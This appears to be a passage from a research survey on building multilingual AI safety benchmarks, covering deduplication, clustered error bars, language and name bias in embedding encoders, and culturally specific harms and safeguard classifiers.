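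Some text collections already keep duplicates or a record of them. *Institutional Books* (2026) marks repeated passages and lets users decide what to do with them. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) keeps one document per group and records a weight that rises with the size of the group, up to a limit. Giving larger groups more weight is the opposite of what a benchmark with many copies of one template needs, but it would make sense if the repeats reflected how often people make a request.

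Clustered standard errors correct the other problem, false precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula as

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different prompts i and j in the same group. If scores within groups tend to fall on the same side of the average, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and SE is about right.

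One of Miller's examples is MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. For an Anthropic model, the ordinary standard error was 0.86 percentage points and the clustered one was 1.62. Keeping only one version of each problem would have raised the standard error to about 0.86 × √10, or 2.7 points. The nine extra versions were therefore worth keeping, even though they were far from independent (ρ works out at roughly 0.28).

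This holds more generally. With k groups of m prompts each, and a variance of σ² for a single prompt's score, the variance of the average is

(σ²/k) × [1/m + (1 − 1/m)ρ]

Keeping one prompt per group makes the variance σ²/k. The term in square brackets is never greater than 1, so with groups of equal size, deleting repeats can't make the average more precise. It does leave fewer prompts to run and judge.

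Weighting and clustered errors both require someone to decide which prompts belong together. Builders who generated prompts from templates can use their own records, but others may need an encoder, with the errors already described. A wrong match does less harm here than in deduplication. If an encoder groups a stalking prompt with a phishing prompt, weighting makes the two count as one prompt, and the clustered error hardly changes if their results are unrelated. Deduplication would delete one of them. Failing to group real repeats, however, leaves the error bars too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals can be unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items, and favours a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

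A benchmark builder can also include several forms of each request on purpose, and report both the average unsafe rate and the share of requests that get an unsafe response in at least one form. Another useful measure is how often a model refuses some forms of a request but not others. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, this happened for 38.6% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 15% to 18% with the two GPT models.

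On a fixed budget, testing more wordings of each request means testing fewer requests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 different templates and 9.2 with ten variants of each of ten templates. A benchmark builder who mainly wants to estimate the average unsafe rate should therefore spend the budget on different requests. A builder who wants to find requests that get unsafe responses in some wordings but not others could test every request once and add two more wordings for a random subset.

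## How other languages and cultures appear in embedding space

Translating a prompt changes nearly every word but should leave the request the same. Embedding models differ in how strongly a text's language affects its embedding, and this can make a benchmark's coverage look broader or narrower than it is.

An encoder that aligns languages well places a translation next to its original, so deduplication deletes one of them. The benchmark may then lose a useful test, because a model can refuse a request in one language and answer it in another. Zhou and colleagues found a similar inconsistency across different forms of a request. If the encoder aligns languages poorly, it groups prompts by language, so translated copies look like new material and raise the benchmark's diversity score without testing any new risk.

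An invented example shows both errors. Suppose language accounts for a share λ of an embedding's squared length and the request accounts for the rest, and that different languages and different requests point in unrelated directions. The similarity of two prompts is then

cos = (1 − λ) × [same request] + λ × [same language]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if not. At λ = 0.1, a prompt and its translation have a similarity of 0.9, and two different requests in one language have a similarity of 0.1. At λ = 0.6, the two similarities are 0.4 and 0.6.

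An example benchmark has three English prompts, about phishing, stalking and illegal gun sales. The table shows the mean pairwise distance between its prompts before and after adding three more.

| Benchmark | Well-aligned encoder (λ = 0.1) | Badly aligned encoder (λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Three English prompts | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Plus Korean translations of all three | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Plus three new requests in English | 0.90 | 0.40 |
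| Plus three new requests in Korean | 0.96 | 0.76 |

At a threshold of 0.85, deduplication with the well-aligned encoder deletes all three translations. Deduplication with the badly aligned encoder keeps them, and they raise the diversity score from 0.40 to 0.68, while adding three new English requests leaves it at 0.40. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 is worse, because it leaves one prompt in each of the two languages, and both could be about phishing.

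The new Korean requests might concern fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean rental system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this as an example of a harm that nobody would find by translating generic English prompts. With the badly aligned encoder, such requests add only slightly more to the measured coverage than the translations do.

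### Whether a translation tests anything new

How much deleting translations matters depends on whether models respond to them differently. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They ran every prompt ten times, which produced 1.9 million replies.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most in English, although people often assume that models are least safe in languages with little training data. The 22 included all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Only about 2% of Grok's replies showed that it had failed to understand the prompt, so incomprehension explains little of this gap. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

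Zhang and colleagues then separated the effect of a language from the effect of translating a particular prompt. For prompt i, model j and language L, they estimated

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the language's general difficulty is γ, and the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language is τ. The parameter α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

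At least some translations of a prompt provide information that the original doesn't. τ accounts for the part of a translation's results that the prompt's English results and the general effect of each language don't predict. Leaving it out lowered the AUROC for predicting held-out results from 0.940 to 0.888. Estimates of τ from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.90, so it isn't just noise.

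Embedding similarity does little to predict τ. Zhang and colleagues scored each translation with four automatic measures, including its cosine similarity to the English prompt under LaBSE, a multilingual encoder. Translation quality had a correlation of only about −0.10 with τ, so it explained about 1% of the variation. However, most of the translations were good, and this narrow range of quality may have weakened the correlation.

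A few bad translations did matter, such as one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car" in one language and so made a harmful request harmless. Native speakers also examined 30 accurate translations with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or a phrase that seemed less threatening in their culture.

Translation may matter less for the safest models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared safety scores on 670 English prompts with those on the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 on the English prompts and 0.53 on the full set. The full set includes the English prompts, so the model's average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49. Two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher on the full set than in English.

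Builders who translate their own prompts already know which ones are translations of each other, so they don't need an encoder to find the repeats. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes XSafety, a benchmark with 2,800 queries in ten languages, as having 28,000 instances. Deduplicating it with an encoder might leave about 2,800 prompts if the encoder aligns the languages well, or all 28,000 if it aligns them badly. It would be clearer to report 2,800 requests in ten languages, deduplicate within each language, and group the translations when calculating error bars, as Miller did for maths problems.

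### Evidence that embeddings cluster by language

Even multilingual encoders can group texts by language. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested one such encoder, multilingual-e5-large, on a search task built from 488 passages, each in ten languages. For every question, the encoder ranked all 4,880 passages by cosine similarity, and all ten versions of the right passage counted as correct.

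For Chinese questions, an average of 2.6 of the top 20 passages were correct. Of the wrong ones, 97.7% were in Chinese, although Chinese passages made up only a tenth of the collection. The encoder ranked irrelevant Chinese passages above correct ones in other languages. Searching a multilingual benchmark for the neighbours of a Chinese safety prompt could have the same problem, though that task compares prompts with prompts rather than questions with passages.

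In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) used safety prompts to group languages. They translated the MultiJail prompts into 100 languages, embedded the translations with XLM-R, averaged the embeddings for each language, and sorted the averages into eight groups with k-means. XLM-R is a multilingual language model trained to fill in missing words, not to measure similarity. Every language had the same prompts, so differences in harm can't explain the groups. However, the averages don't show where individual prompts lie, and k-means would have returned groups even if the languages had no natural clusters.

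These clusters helped Bansal and Mishra choose 13 languages from across the groups to train a safety classifier, which they then applied to all 100. The same grouping by language would distort a coverage map. If someone pooled benchmarks in several languages and had a language model name the clusters from a list of harms, as Bennion and colleagues did with English prompts, prompts grouped together because they were in Tamil might be labeled "privacy".

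*Steering beyond Language* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence's embedding was closer to that of an unrelated sentence in the same language than to that of its translation. The embeddings came from LLaMA-2-7B, an ordinary language model rather than an encoder, without any further training. Lin, Li and colleagues prompted the model to condense each sentence into one word and used its hidden state at the last position as the embedding. Their texts were 1,500 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, in 18 languages.

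On average, the cosine distance to a translation was 86% of the distance to an unrelated sentence in the same language. Encoders trained on matched translations should place translations much closer together, so the 36.2% figure shouldn't be applied to them. The figure is more relevant to methods like RACC, which computes coverage from a tested model's hidden states. If RACC's directions partly reflect language, adding translations to a benchmark could raise its RACC score. But RACC uses middle layers and Lin and colleagues used the last layer, so this needs testing.

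### Removing the language signal

Both teams tried to remove language information from the embeddings. Kim, Yoon and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each embedding into a long list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. They found the features that were active in at least 99.9% of the texts in a language, set them to zero and reconstructed the embeddings. This method requires a language label for every text.

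The table shows the average share of the ten correct passages that appeared in the top 20 results, by the language of the question.

| Language of question | Original embeddings | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72% | 75% |
| Spanish | 66% | 73% |
| French | 66% | 71% |
| Italian | 62% | 73% |
| Portuguese | 56% | 71% |
| Japanese | 48% | 70% |
| Arabic | 48% | 67% |
| Hindi | 33% | 41% |
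| Chinese | 26% | 68% |
| Russian | 18% | 20% |
| Average | 50% | 63% |

Chinese improved most, while Hindi remained far behind. Russian barely changed, but it scored 89% on a second dataset even before the removal, so its low score here may reflect this dataset more than the language. A standard remedy for anisotropy, which removes the strongest directions in the embeddings whatever they represent, left the average at 50%. Correcting anisotropy therefore doesn't necessarily correct an encoder's preference for texts in the same language.

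Lin and colleagues used translations to find the directions to remove:

1. For each sentence, average the hidden states of its translations.
2. Subtract this average from each translation's hidden state. The translations share a meaning, so what remains should mostly reflect language.
3. Find the q directions along which these remainders vary most, and make them the columns of a matrix B.
4. For any new text with hidden state h, written as a row of numbers, use h − (hB)Bᵀ instead.

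They used 15 languages and set q to 14. The 15 language averages, measured from their common mean, span at most 14 dimensions, so 14 directions can be enough to remove the average differences between languages. They applied the last step in the model's later layers.

Removing certain directions from LLaMA-2-7B's embeddings raised its score from 25 to 49 out of 100 on a task of finding each sentence's translation, in English and about 200 other languages. Removing random directions instead slightly lowered the score. The newer Qwen3-8B improved from 33 to 62. Scores on tasks within a single language also rose, from an average of 44 to 51 for LLaMA-2-7B, which suggests that the removed directions had also been interfering with comparisons of meaning. But even after the directions were removed, translation matching remained unreliable for many languages.

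Removing the language part can replace one error with the other. In the invented example, every translation would then have a similarity of 1 to its original. The diversity score would no longer reward translated copies, but deduplication would delete all of them at any threshold. It's therefore safer to deduplicate within each language first and use the embeddings without the language part only to compare coverage between languages.

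Removing language directions also can't help an encoder that processes a language poorly. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, two encoders that place images and captions in the same space. Both match images with captions much less accurately in languages such as Swahili and Bengali than in English. A simple classifier could identify a caption's language from its embedding more than 99% of the time. Removing the directions the classifier relied on reduced its accuracy to about chance, but changed image matching in the weaker languages by at most 1.5 percentage points.

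A different intervention raised the share of Swahili captions that MetaCLIP-2 matched to the right image from 22% to 69%. Near the end of the model's processing, it replaced the hidden state that summarizes the Swahili caption with the one from the English version. This suggests that the problem arises while the encoder processes the caption, before it produces the final embedding.

These results are compatible with the other two studies. Multilingual text search unfairly favors passages in the question's own language, and removing the language signal corrects this. Images have no language, so there is no such bias to remove. For a Swahili safety prompt, removing the language signal might stop it from clustering with other Swahili prompts but still leave it beside the wrong English prompt.

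### Languages an encoder was not built for

MiniLM and MPNet, which many safety researchers use, are mainly English encoders. MiniLM's vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces is mostly English, so it breaks Korean or Hindi text into letters and short fragments and replaces many Chinese characters with a single placeholder for unknown text. Two Chinese prompts with different meanings can therefore become nearly identical input, and deduplication could delete one of them. Splitting words into letters also makes a long prompt reach MiniLM's 256-piece limit sooner, and text past that limit has no effect on the embedding.

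A multilingual encoder is a better choice, but multilingual encoders differ in which languages they support. *One Instruction Does Not Fit All* (2026) compared eight of them on 12 Indian languages. BGE-M3 and LaBSE support all 12, but three of the others support only four (Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu). Each encoder's average covers only the languages it supports, so an encoder can have a good average without supporting the other eight.

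The standard tests also have gaps. In *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025) report that many tasks in MMTEB, a large collection of multilingual tests for encoders, include few or no African languages. A high MMTEB score is therefore weak evidence that an encoder can tell two Hausa prompts apart. Their extension covers 59 languages, but the number of African languages per task ranges from 2 to 56. They also adapted a multilingual version of E5 to African languages, and it had the highest average score of the open-weight encoders they tested.

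For South Asia, *Task-Conditional Flow Matching for Balanced Multilingual Text Embedding Adaptation* (2026) uses Indic MTEB, which covers 25 languages. *L3Cube-IndicHeadline-ID* (2025) tested encoders on news headlines in Indian languages. A Kannada-specific encoder scored highest, at 0.89, while Marathi and Bengali scored lower with every encoder. A single similarity threshold is unlikely to be equally strict for every language in a benchmark that covers several of them.

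Mixed and informal language is even harder to place in embedding space. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench for Singapore, with over 5,000 examples in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Singlish, a local variety of English, borrows from the other three languages. An English encoder might handle the English words in a Singlish prompt but miss the meaning of the borrowed word that makes it an insult. Testing encoders on each language separately wouldn't reveal this error.

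### Names can outweigh the plot

Translated prompts often keep the English names from the originals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) warns that this creates mixed-language inputs and makes safety tests less effective. Replacing the English names with local ones helps, but it can also make an existing prompt look like a new one in embedding space.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, measured how changing names affects embedding similarity in 14 encoders. They took English summaries of films and books, made 20 versions of each by replacing only the names of people and countries, and compared every pair of versions. The average similarity for film plots was 0.71 with MiniLM, 0.77 with MPNet and 0.89 with Gemini. Across all 14 encoders, the averages for film and book plots ranged from 0.68 to 0.89.

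At a threshold of 0.85, MiniLM would treat a typical pair of these versions as different texts. A benchmark builder could take one fraud prompt, substitute names from 20 countries and appear to have covered fraud in all 20 countries. The effect may be smaller in safety prompts than in plot summaries, because plot summaries are full of names and many safety prompts contain none.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy also give an example with three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second tells the same story about Jelani, in different words. In the third, Alejandro tracks an injured bird and eats it. Thirteen of the 14 encoders placed the first story closer to the third than to the second. Like Frias's unmatched test, this example mixes two effects, because the second story changes both the name and most of the other words. The plot summaries are better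 evidence because only the names change.

One proposed remedy is to remove names before embedding a text, which works without retraining the encoder. But some safety benchmarks test whether a model treats people differently depending on their apparent ethnicity, and removing the names would make those prompts exact duplicates. Removing place names can also remove a request's local context. A benchmark builder could embed prompts both with and without names, then read the pairs that are close only when the names are missing.

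### Harms that translation leaves out

Even a perfect multilingual encoder can only arrange the prompts it is given. If all of those prompts were first written in English, their coverage reflects what the people writing in English considered harmful. This is a version of the Western bias that Bennion and colleagues acknowledge in their map.

For XL-SafetyBench, Choi and colleagues defined 50 kinds of harm for each of ten countries. Half are the same everywhere, such as voice phishing, and half are specific to the country, such as *jeonse* fraud. Language models proposed the categories and wrote the prompts in the local language, and two native speakers per country chose the best ones. For most countries, translated English prompts would probably miss many of the 25 local categories.

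A second part of the benchmark tests whether models notice cultural problems in ordinary requests. For example, someone might ask for help planning an event in South Korea and mention printing name tags in red ink, which is taboo there. Ten leading models recognized problems like this 83% of the time on average when users raised them in a short, direct query, but 50% of the time when they were one detail in a longer request. An encoder would probably place the South Korea request near other event-planning requests, since the red ink is a small part of the text.

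Average recognition ranged from 70% for the United States to 38% for India. Each country has only one language in the benchmark, so Choi and colleagues can't separate the effect of language from that of culture. Models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to detect more cultural problems, but most of that relationship came from three open-weight models. Among the other seven, it was weak and not statistically significant, so cultural awareness wasn't simply a by-product of jailbreak resistance.

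*BabelSafe* (2026) draws its risk categories from 17 regional sets of AI regulations and covers 13 language settings. Native speakers of Southeast Asian languages approved the 13,830 prompts in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which found that safeguards, the classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, did worse on these languages and cultures than on English benchmarks.

Translated and locally written prompts are difficult to compare fairly. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes LinguaSafe as a mixture of translated, culturally adapted and locally written prompts in 12 languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports that LinguaSafe has 45,000 entries. But Zhang and colleagues note that only a fraction are locally written and that these have no matching versions in other languages. If a model fails more often on the local prompts, the cause could be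 the language, the culture or the difficulty of the requests.

### How SEA-Guard built its cultural data

Training the safeguards for Southeast Asia in *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) required far more cultural examples than people could write. The researchers began with a grid of 8,904 combinations of 53 topics, seven countries, eight chatbot uses and three levels of harm. Their system favoured the combinations with the fewest examples so far. A language model then wrote prompts in English and a local language from the viewpoint of six personas, such as a local teenager or a foreign visitor. Further checks removed prompts that didn't fit the intended country or level of harm.

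Tasawong and colleagues explain that people in Myanmar bathe Buddha images at the start of the Songkran festival, while people in Thailand do so at the end, so a suggestion that suits one country may be inappropriate in the other. An encoder could easily place the Myanmar and Thai versions of such a suggestion close together, or separate them only because the country names differ.

Researchers deduplicated one multilingual safety dataset without an encoder. In synthetic data, safe examples are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a classifier can learn the sentence pattern instead of the harm. To counter this, they used a bag-of-words classifier, which considers the words in a prompt but not their order, and deleted the examples whose label it could predict with confidence. This reduced the data from a million examples per language to 870,000, and performance after training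 was comparable.

Removing prompts whose labels are easy to predict avoids the problem of aligning languages, but it doesn't target semantic duplicates. It would keep both copies of a duplicated prompt if the label were hard to predict, but it might remove the only prompt about a particular slur because the slur makes the label predictable. This is reasonable for training data, but it could remove a benchmark's only test of a risk.

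Native speakers reviewed a sample and rated about 80% of it high quality and 8% low quality. Most of the low-quality examples were in Burmese, where the language model sometimes mixed in Thai and English.

The table compares the largest SEA-Guard model with three other safeguards at detecting harmful prompts in Southeast Asian languages. All the prompts come from SEA-SafeguardBench, which some of SEA-Guard's developers also built. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, and 100 is perfect.

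| Safeguard | General | Cultural, in the wild | Cultural, content generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard, 12 billion parameters | 93.6 | 99.0 | 61.7 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | 82.5 | 96.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.0 | 98.0 | 47.6 |
| LlamaGuard 3, 8 billion | 90.4 | 95.6 | 44.1 |

SEA-Guard scored 32 points lower on the cultural content-generation prompts than on general prompts, but it scored higher on the other cultural set than on either. Part of the difference may come from the metric, since random guessing scores higher when more of the prompts are harmful. Comparing models on the same prompts is more reliable. On the cultural content-generation prompts, SEA-Guard scored 14 points higher than Qwen3Guard but only two points higher than the larger ShieldGemma.

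SEA-Guard scored only 59.7 on the English versions of the content-generation prompts, so language explains little of its difficulty. LlamaGuard 3 scored 55.4 in English and 44.1 in the local languages, so both language and culture seem to have lowered its score. A benchmark with only the general prompts, in any number of languages, would have missed most of this weakness.

### Checking an encoder language by language

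It is hard to find a multilingual safety benchmark whose builders tested an encoder in each language before relying on it. Zhang and colleagues probably came closest. They used LaBSE to help score translations and compared the overall pattern with native speakers' ratings in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but they were studying why models fail rather than choosing prompts.

As a simple check, a builder could use the comparison that Lin and colleagues ran on FLORES+. For each language, the builder would take fifty prompts and their translations, and count how often a prompt is closer to an unrelated prompt in the same language than to its own translation. A high count would mean that diversity scores partly reflect the mix of languages. To test whether the encoder distinguishes local harms, the builder could ask native speakers to write pairs of prompts that share a topic but differ in a detail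 that matters in their country, and then reword each prompt. The encoder should place each prompt closer to its rewording than to the other prompt in the pair.
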